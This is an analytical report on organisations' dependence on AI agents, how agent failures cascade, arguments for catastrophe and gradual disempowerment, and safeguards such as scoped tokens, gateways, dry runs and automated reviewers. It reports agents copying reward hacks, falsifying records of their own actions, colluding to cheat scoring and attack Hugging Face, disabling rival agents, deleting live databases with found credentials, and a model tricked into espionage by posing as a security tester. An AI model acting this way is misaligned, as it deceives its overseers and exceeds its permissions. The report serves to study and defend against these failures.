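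For a customer, a legal ban is harder to plan for than an outage. Engineers can't fix it, it may last for years, and the customer may not know whether it has to switch until an appeal ends. The appeals court also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that hosts a model for its customers has much the same ability, though a court might not treat it the same way.

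### Is this worse than depending on electricity?

Organisations already depend on things they could not replace. Few offices could work for long without electricity, and many companies would stop trading if their cloud provider failed. They accept this dependence because failures are rare and the benefits are large. Nobody expects a shop to keep staff who can do its accounts without electricity, so it may seem odd to demand that it keep staff who can work without agents.

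The comparison with electricity is a good argument against treating all dependence as a failure. A company may sensibly decide that an occasional lost day costs less than keeping people trained. But a till works the same whoever generates its electricity, while an agent may behave differently when the model behind it changes. People also still know how to do their jobs after a power cut. And agents need electricity and usually cloud services, so they add a new way to fail without removing the old ones.

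Cloud services are a closer comparison, because moving between providers can be slow and expensive. But a cloud provider mostly stores data and runs programs that its customers chose, while an agent also makes decisions, such as who gets a refund. A company that loses its agents may therefore need someone who knows how to make those decisions, as well as the replacement service it would need after losing a cloud provider.

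Agents could also reduce dependence. Many organisations rely on old software that only a few employees near retirement understand. An agent can read the code, describe what it does and write down undocumented procedures. It could also help to convert prompts and test a replacement model, which would reduce the work of switching. Riva and colleagues cite a long case study of a healthcare system in which generative AI expanded the organisation's ability to find, create and transfer knowledge, but only alongside suitable structures, processes and skills. Somebody still has to check that the written procedures are right, ideally by following them while the experienced employees are still there to correct mistakes.

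Common protocols help with part of the problem. If the shop connects its five systems through MCP, another supplier's model can use the same connections. The shop's prompts, its agent's memory and its knowledge of where the old model went wrong are harder to transfer. And if the staff have forgotten how to issue a refund, a protocol doesn't help unless another agent is ready to take over.

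## How failures spread, and whether they could become catastrophic

If one shop's agent fails, customers can buy elsewhere. Buying elsewhere doesn't help if the fault spreads to the shop's supplier and courier, or if every shop has the same fault on the same day. One fault can become many because other systems rely on an agent's output, because agents react to each other's reactions, or because many organisations use the same flawed model.

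### Errors that pass as good data

Suppose the warehouse software wrongly lists boots as out of stock, so the shop's agent orders ten more pairs. The supplier's agent treats the order as a sign of rising demand and books factory time, and the factory's agent buys leather. Each system checks that the order is complete and comes from a known customer, but none can check whether the shop needed the boots. Correcting the stock record a week later doesn't undo the leather purchase.

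Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind watched false results spread in a similar way, according to the technology site tbreak. They gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and a shared library for their results. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through the library to the remaining open problems. Some agents audited the fakes, warned others and filed complaints. But skybrian notes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, that nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

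### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An agent could be honest and submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

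When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code. If the record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat signals permission and shows other agents a method that works, and that rejecting it removes the permission but leaves the method visible. If that is right, removing rejected work from the shared record should help more than labelling it.

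Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

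In a separate, less reassuring experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. But the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so restarting agents between tasks may remove much of the effect.

These results probably overstate how often agents would cheat in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass, whereas most real tasks have an honest way to succeed. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be unwise to assume that one company's models are immune.

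### Agents that react to one another

Agents can also cause a failure together even when each one is behaving sensibly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Retrying a job that hasn't gone through is reasonable, but the agents set up programs that retried 30 times a second and flooded the system. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

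Whether such a loop dies out depends on r, the average number of further actions each action sets off. If r is below 1, a single action leads to 1/(1 − r) actions in total, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the number of actions in each round grows until something runs out. At r = 1.1, each round is only 10% bigger than the last, but the fiftieth is over 100 times the size of the first. Agents that respond within a second would reach the fiftieth round in under a minute.

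Limiting how often each agent may act, or pausing them all briefly, can bring r below 1. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second automatic halt in one futures market was enough to steady prices there, according to the US regulators' report on the crash.

Conflicting instructions can also set off a loop. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and shutting down each other's work. With the newer model Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, though in some runs one agent first locked out the others.

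A company that owns all the agents involved can stop them or give them all the same instruction. But Reid and colleagues warn that failures between different organisations' agents may be beyond any single organisation's control. If a shop's agent and a supplier's agent keep reversing each other's changes to an order, each firm can switch off only its own agent.

### One flaw in ten firms

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance that their agents fail on a given day. The failures might have independent causes, such as a separate set-up mistake at each firm, or a common cause, such as a situation in which the model they all use fails.

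| | Independent causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

Suppose each of ten firms fails on 1% of days. If the failures have independent causes, at least one firm fails on about one day in ten, but its competitors can nearly always serve its customers. If the failures share a cause, they happen on only one day in a hundred, but all ten firms fail together and none can help the others. A firm can't tell which situation it is in from its own failure rate alone.

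Even if only a tenth of each firm's risk comes from the common cause, all ten firms will fail together about once every three years.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that agents built on the same model behave alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their copy of a project. In another, many agents that were free to build anything chose similar projects and ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, because agents will have different instructions and histories and will run on different companies' models. A shared model also lets its supplier fix a flaw for every customer at once, an advantage the table leaves out.

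The same concern applies to automated checks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that an agent's monitor should always be a different model from the agent, ideally one from a different model family. Otherwise, whatever misleads the agent may mislead its monitor too.

### Tightly coupled systems

Engineers faced these problems long before AI agents existed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to disaster. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last with little slack, so a fault reaches the next part before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident however careful its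 staff were. People on the spot need to use their judgement when a system is complex, but everyone needs to follow a fixed plan immediately when it is tightly coupled, and an organisation can't easily do both.

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital had an accident of this kind. According to a later order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm had put new software on seven of its eight servers. A signal meant for the new software switched on an old, unused program on the eighth. That program didn't track which orders had been filled, so it kept sending them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, but this made those servers do the same thing. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

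An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Knight's loss also shows that a fast failure doesn't always spread. It nearly destroyed the firm, which investors rescued within days, but the stock market kept trading.

Agents can increase complexity, because nobody writes down their steps beforehand, and coupling, because they often replace a person who would have read an order before passing it on. Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. But those crews train constantly, whereas companies often adopt agents so that fewer people have to know the work.

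### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in the US in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes what was known by 18 November. Microsoft's email service went offline for nearly a day, affecting 450 million users, and the company blamed two bugs in its network software. A router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. The National Security Agency's internal network for classified information also failed, and officials did not give the cause. Apple and several large banks had outages too.

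Officials ruled out cyberattacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the authorities believed the disruptions occurred because companies were patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before. AI models have found thousands of these flaws, and companies are hurrying to fix them before attackers with similar models can use them. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.

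The evidence for this explanation is stronger for some outages than for others. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. Stanciuc relays a newspaper report that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same, but that report relies on three unnamed people. The causes Microsoft and the FAA gave don't obviously involve patches for flaws that AI had found. Administration officials also said the outages were not connected.

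None of these officials blamed AI agents running the systems, so the headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) is easy to misread. Forlini adds that it is unclear how much of the fault lay with people who approved patches without checking them, and how much with the advice they got from AI tools.

Even if the patching explanation is right, the outages resemble the example of the ten firms, because organisations with separate systems came under the same pressure in the same weeks and so failed at around the same time. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse.

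### The argument for catastrophe

None of these failures was a catastrophe, in the sense of deaths or losses on a national or global scale that people could not repair for years. The argument that AI agents could cause one has four premises:

1. Agents have broad access to systems that matter.
2. They act faster than people can correct them.
3. Many of them pursue a harmful aim, or make the same mistake, at the same time.
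4. Organisations depend on them so much that shutting them down would also do serious harm.

All four premises have to be true of the same systems. An agent with a harmful aim but no access can do little, and people can switch off an agent that nobody needs. Nobody has good estimates of how likely each premise is. If each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But they are not independent, because a company that connects an agent to more systems will usually come to depend on it more, so the real figure would be higher.

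### How broad is agents' access?

Individual agents often have more access than their tasks need, as Amazon and PocketOS discovered. But that access is divided between organisations, so a shop's agent can spend the shop's money and has no credentials for the bank next door. A fault could spread from one to the other only through a shared model, a shared supplier or a chain of transactions. The theft of Drift's tokens shows that a shared supplier can be such a route.

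Operators also often isolate the most dangerous systems, such as the controls of power stations, from the internet. Agents appear to be moving closer to these systems. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in the HSToday opinion article *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that AI systems already manage energy distribution and manufacturing processes. She doesn't say how many such systems there are or what limits their operators have set, and one would need to know both to judge the danger.

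Isolation is also better at keeping attackers out than at preventing mistakes. If Warner's office is right about the NSA, a patch disrupted one of the country's most protected networks with no intruder involved. Current evidence therefore supports giving AI agents broad access within many organisations, but not yet to systems whose failure would kill people.

### Can people correct agents in time?

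Agents can act faster than people can respond, as PocketOS found. The premise also requires that the damage be hard to undo. PocketOS got its data back, and the market soon recovered from the Flash Crash, but the harm from a blackout that stops hospital equipment or a leak of medical records can't be reversed in the same way.

Institutions also adapt. After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual stocks, and Railway now delays deletions made through the route that PocketOS's agent used. These changes are a good reason to expect fewer repeats of the same accidents, but they offer less reassurance about a failure too large to recover from, or about systems that change faster than their rules. The premise is well supported for digital systems and much less so for physical ones, where machinery, deliveries and people slow things down.

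### Harmful aims

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used agents built on Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as what data to take.

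The group persuaded the model to help by posing as a security company that was testing its clients' defences. It also split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The agents mostly used standard, freely available security tools, and the group's own software mainly connected them. The case supports the claim that an AI can do harm through existing software, although people chose the goal and did much of the set-up.

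Claude also hampered the operation by often overstating what it had found and occasionally making up data, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but models have improved considerably since 2025, so it may now be a smaller one. Anthropic's account is the main source for the case, and the company could see only the activity that went through Claude.

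A harmful aim can also arise without anyone intending it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and began looking together for ways to cheat the automated scoring. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

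The agents kept up this activity for days. One agent coordinated much of the work by assigning tasks to others, and some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all of it small in scale. According to Anderson, OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without realizing what it was. The agents later set it up again.

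The test conditions made an attack more likely than in ordinary use. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models less inclined to refuse hacking requests. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so some details may change. Still, it is hard to dismiss the central finding that hundreds of agents adopted a goal nobody had given them and learned from one another how to pursue it.

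Together with Vaid's experiments, these cases make the third premise the best supported of the four. But the cases were far from catastrophic. The spies stole data from a handful of organisations, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get better scores.

### Would shutting agents down do serious harm?

In the espionage case, Anthropic could ban the group's accounts without harming anyone else. Withdrawing a model that thousands of hospitals and banks used to run their daily work would be far more disruptive.

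That situation may be a long way off. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and getting organisations to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. A better model can be released suddenly, but a hospital still has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to find and fix many problems while agents still do little essential work.

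AI's rapid progress since then doesn't refute a claim about adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will determine the pace of adoption. They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, so they are not arguing that slow adoption alone makes society safe.

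Slow adoption would weaken the premises about access and dependence. It would protect much less against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for their victims to adopt agents. The organisations that the spies attacked in 2025 were targets whether or not they used agents.

The premise about dependence currently has the least support. Most measured agent activity is in software development, where teams can usually tolerate losing a day. But dependence could grow without much warning, since a company may discover how much it relies on its agents only when they stop. The router fault at the FAA also shows how disruptive it already is to lose ordinary software that many people need at once.

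### A fictional cascade in 2028

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with an imagined disaster that spreads from one company's agents to another's. In July 2028 a minor bug disrupts a major internet provider. Companies' agents respond by starting up servers at other cloud firms, whose agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock out new customers. Companies then switch to their own servers, and the extra demand for electricity leads the power utilities' agents to impose blackouts. Driverless cars stop in the road and block ambulances, millions of investors' agents trade on the confusion, and hundreds of people die before order returns.

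The essay calls the story fiction and invites experts to quibble with the details. It appears on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, with no author's name and no credit to an earlier publisher. Someone other than Schneier probably wrote it, because it discusses him in the third person. Its references to other publications suggest a date in late 2025.

The story mainly shows that a catastrophe would not need a malicious agent, since every agent in it does exactly what its owner wants. Some of its steps are more plausible than others. Anthropic's flooded job queue is a small version of the rush for servers. The blackout could happen only if utilities let agents cut off power without a person's approval, and the traffic jam only if cars could not drive without a connection. Each added step makes the whole sequence less likely, and any one firm could have stopped it by limiting its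 agents' requests or keeping a person in charge of a critical decision.

### Losing influence slowly

A catastrophe could also happen without a sudden failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. In the US, about 60% of national output goes to workers' pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output.

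If AI comes to do most work better and more cheaply than people, companies that still employ people, or closely supervise their AI, would lose out to companies that don't. People would earn less, so businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could try to reverse this, but the companies that profit from it could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

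Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain comfortable but no longer decide much about how the economy develops. In a more extreme one, people cannot afford land, energy or other necessities, even though the economy is growing. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

This argument relies on dependence, and on the claim that people lose their influence once nobody needs their work. The agents needn't be fast, malicious or mistaken, and every step could be a reasonable decision by a company that wants to keep up with its competitors. The claim about influence is open to doubt, because retired people do little paid work and still have considerable political power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live in societies that depend on other people's work, as every society so far has. Their argument also assumes that AI keeps getting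 better at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share.

Slow decline and sudden failure could also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which many small disruptions weaken society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. An economy would be vulnerable in this way if all its firms had lost the staff who could work without agents.

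So far there is little evidence that people are losing influence in this way. Weaker hiring of junior staff in occupations exposed to AI fits the first step of the argument, but it could have other causes. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that the share of US output paid for labour has changed little for over a century. A lasting fall in that share as agents took on more work would strengthen their argument.

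## Limiting and checking actions before they take effect

An agent's mistake can spread only once a system acts on it, so organisations try to catch mistakes before then. Suppose the small shop's agent asks to refund £80 for the missing boots. The shop can put several barriers between that request and the payment, and each stops different mistakes.

### From the request to the refund

The simplest barrier is to give the agent its own account with the payment service instead of the owner's login. The shop can then withhold permissions that only the owner needs, such as changing the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The owner can also see which refunds the agent made, and can switch off its account without losing their own access. A separate account doesn't prevent wrong refunds, because the agent needs permission to issue refunds to do its job. Separate accounts also need upkeep.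 A company with 40 agents that each use five systems has 200 accounts to set up, review and eventually close.

A short-lived token narrows the access further. When a complaint arrives, the program around the model could obtain a token that allows one refund of up to £80 on one order and expires after ten minutes. A thief who copied it would gain almost nothing, whereas the intruder who took Drift's tokens used them for ten days.

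Like Hardy's capability, the token protects other customers' orders from a misleading email, but only if the program gets the order number from a source the customer can't tamper with, such as a complaints page that requires a login. If the agent can get a token for any order it names, an email that tricks it into naming the wrong order will also get it a token for that order. The token doesn't show whether the parcel is really missing. The payment service may not offer permissions this narrow, or the token may expire while the agent waits for another system, leaving the task half finished.

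If the payment service can't issue such a token, the shop can put a gateway in front of it. A gateway is an ordinary program that holds the real payment key and forwards only requests that fit its rules. The agent never receives the key, so it can't leak it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes a similar arrangement, in which a vault keeps the credentials and gives callers only a reference to them.

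The gateway might allow one refund per order, up to £100 per refund and £3,000 per day. The one-refund limit would stop the duplicate payment that can follow a timeout. The daily limit would reduce losses if the agent got stuck in a loop across many orders. At one £80 refund a second, the agent could pay out £288,000 in an hour without the daily limit, but the gateway would stop it after 37 refunds. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends enforcing spending limits outside the model in this way, because a written instruction to stay within budget works only if the model follows it.

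Even within the limits, the agent could refund 37 of the wrong customers every day. The limits also block legitimate refunds on unusual days. If a courier's van caught fire with 60 of the shop's £80 parcels on board, 23 customers would have to wait for their refunds until the next day or until somebody raised the daily limit. And a gateway protects the shop only if the agent has no other route to the payment service, such as a forgotten key in a file.

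Before any of this goes live, the shop can try the agent on copies of its systems. Many payment services have a test mode in which no money moves. A trial there might reveal that the agent refunds 80p instead of £80 because the service counts in pence. Trials won't reveal problems that exist only in the live records, and somebody has to keep the copies up to date.

A dry run tests a single real action just before it takes effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the proposed command there without network access, and gives a separate model a short report of what the command did. If that model approves, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

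The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file it reads. A dry run shows which it would delete. Wu and colleagues tested 102 tasks with damage hidden in this way. Harm occurred in 71.6% of them with no checks, in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, and in 7.8% with the dry run. The dry-run system, in which a model reviews a report of the dry run, wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks, compared with 61.8% for the same model without the report. A decision typically took about three seconds, and the dry run added half a second to each approved command.

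This kind of dry run doesn't work for the refund, because restoring the shop's files can't return money that has left its account. With the network off, the report would show only that the agent had tried to contact the payment service. Wu and colleagues also warn that harmful code could detect the test and avoid doing harm until the test ended.

Finally, the shop can require a second approval for irreversible actions. An employee who sees the refund request beside the courier's tracking page might notice that a neighbour signed for the parcel. But reviewing 30 refunds a day at two minutes each takes an hour. The reviewer may also just click yes, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did with a dangerous command. South and colleagues suggest leaving common cases to fixed rules and asking a person only about cases the rules neither allow nor forbid. The shop could, for example, approve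 small refunds automatically and send those over £100 to the owner.

### Who authorised the refund?

A month later, the shop's accountant may ask who authorised the refund. If the agent used the owner's login, the payment service's records will simply name the owner. South and colleagues propose three digital tokens that together give a fuller answer:

- A user token identifies the person, as an ordinary login does.
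- An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

The payment service would check these tokens before paying. Its records could then show that the owner had authorised this agent to refund up to £80 on this order that afternoon. The design extends OAuth and a related login standard, so services could build on systems they already run.

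The record is only as precise as the permission. If the owner signs a token that says "handle complaints", the record shows that the agent had authority but not whether that authority covered a particular refund. South and colleagues therefore recommend starting with limits on resources, such as files and accounts. Ordinary software can enforce read-only access to a folder even if an attacker has fooled the model. Plain-language limits on tasks are easier to write but too ambiguous to rely on alone. A language model could turn them into strict rules, which the user would check before they took effect.

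Standards bodies are developing similar ideas. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft called *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026). It gives each token one field for the agent that acts and another for whoever it acts for, plus an optional field that can describe the agent's limits. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, explain in another draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. An IETF working group has since adopted their draft. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the US standards agency NIST to demonstrate how identity standards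 can work for agents.

In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a long chain of delegation trace an agent's authority back to a person. If the shop's agent hands the refund to a subagent, which uses another agent to make the payment, the payment service may have to rely on the shop's claim about who authorised it.

### Separating instructions from data

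A customer's email can mislead an agent because the model reads it together with the shop's instructions. One defence is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called CaMeL that does this. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. To get a fact from untrusted text, the program calls a reading model that has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break its rules.

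For the refund, the program might extract the order number from the email, check that the order belongs to the sender, look up the parcel and refund the price if the parcel is lost. The planning model never reads the email, so a line such as "refund order 4471 as well" can't add a step to the program. The email could still supply a false order number, so the program needs the ownership check.

The approach is less suitable when the next step depends on what a text says, for example when a customer writes about an unusual problem. On AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The tests used models from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

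Other defences let the agent read everything but check what it reads and does. Anthropic's coding agent scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions and warns the model if it finds any. An automated reviewer also checks the agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test such defences in July 2026 with 72 attacks, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with these checks on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without automated review and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated review.

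The checks account for little of Claude's result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without them. The testers had also refined the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who refined them against the current ones might succeed more often. OpenAI updated its reviewer before Anthropic published the comparison, so OpenAI's figure may be out of date.

### How automated review works

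Anthropic calls its automated review auto mode. By November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's published design begins with fixed rules that let the agent read and search files without further review. The rules also let it edit files inside the current project without further review, because users can inspect and undo those edits. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode sets aside any that would let the agent run almost any command.

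Most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, go to a fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Hiding the results also makes some mistakes harder to catch. If the shop's agent worked under this kind of review, the reviewer would see a request to refund order 4471 but not the customer record showing that the customer had placed order 4417.

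When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. The system also reviews the instructions an agent gives to a subagent, because the subagent's own reviewer would otherwise treat them as the user's request.

### How often it makes mistakes

In March 2026 Anthropic published its own measurements of the system's error rates. Among 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of the agent, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of these but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.

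Harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If agents take 100,000 actions and 50 are dangerous, for example, any of the other 99,950 can trigger a false alarm.

| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 3 | About 8,500 |
| Filter and slower judgement | 8 or 9 | About 400 |

The full system would block 41 or 42 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in eleven would be justified. A person who reviewed every block might soon start to dismiss them. Anthropic's design largely avoids this, because after a false alarm the agent usually tries again without a person having to step in.

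Because 52 is a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, or between 5 and 15 misses in this example. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

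Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the systems it protects. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, this reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these figures aren't comparable with the 17%.

Anthropic also compared automated review with manual approval in real use. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

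This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. For example, 60 harmful sessions are 6% of 1,000 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 2,500. Counting harm across all sessions, not just flagged ones, would avoid this problem. Users also chose which mode to use, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Assigning modes at random in an experiment would prevent that.

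### Do similar models miss the same things?

The reviewer in the March design was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same model family as the agent. Anderson advises avoiding this where possible. Suppose the shop adds another check that also catches 83% of dangerous actions. It would catch about seven of the eight or nine that the original reviewer missed if the two make errors independently, but none if it misses exactly the same actions.

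The reviewer's mistakes about consent may come from a weakness it shares with the agent, since an overeager agent also treats a vague request as permission. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't change how the reviewer interprets the user's request. However, another company's model or a person might interpret the request the same way.

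Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the information a reviewing system receives may matter more than which company's model it uses. They tested five systems that judge actions from text alone, using models from several companies. Harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of the 682 tasks with these systems, compared with 19.7% without review and 6.7% with the dry run. The text-only systems missed damage that was not mentioned in either the request or the command.

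One of the five was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. But with the same agent and reviewing model, replacing that review with the dry run reduced the share of hidden-damage tasks that resulted in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

When Wu and colleagues used a less capable model as the reviewer, however, giving it the dry run's report cut wrongly blocked tasks from 53.9% to 4.9% but did not reduce harm. To find out how much it matters whether the reviewer and the agent share a model family, researchers would have to compare equally capable reviewers from the agent's family and a different one, giving them the same information about the same agent's actions.

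### Would these barriers have stopped PocketOS's agent and Kiro?

PocketOS's agent was already working in a test environment, but this didn't help because the agent could also read a token that worked on the live system. Giving the agent its own account wouldn't have helped either, for the same reason.

A narrower token might have prevented the deletion, depending on what it limited. Abdelwahab says Railway's project tokens limit where the holder can act, but he mentions no limit on what the holder can do there. If PocketOS kept its web domains and its live database in the same project, a project token might still have allowed the deletion. A token that could change only domains would have prevented it. A gateway that held all the company's keys would also have prevented it, because the agent would have found no token in the file.

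A human reviewer might well have approved the deletion, because the request identified the database only by a string of letters and digits and didn't show that it was the live one. Automated review had a better chance of preventing it, because Anthropic instructs its reviewer to block searches for usable credentials, and the agent had to find the token before it could delete anything. But PocketOS was running the agent in Cursor, another company's product, so Anthropic's reviewer was not in use.

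The most direct safeguard would have been to run Kiro under an identity with fewer permissions than the engineer had. A role that couldn't delete the environment would have prevented the interruption, whichever account of the cause is right. Testing the change on a copy of the environment, if Amazon could have done so, might also have shown what it would remove.

After the interruption, Amazon introduced peer review for access to live systems. A colleague who approved only the engineer's access might never have seen the plan to delete and recreate the environment, though one who did see it might well have objected. Kiro also asks for authorisation by default, but this didn't prevent the interruption. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports an anonymous employee's claim that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention. If so, a second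 approval would have helped only if the engineers couldn't skip it.

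## Stopping agents, undoing their actions and working without them

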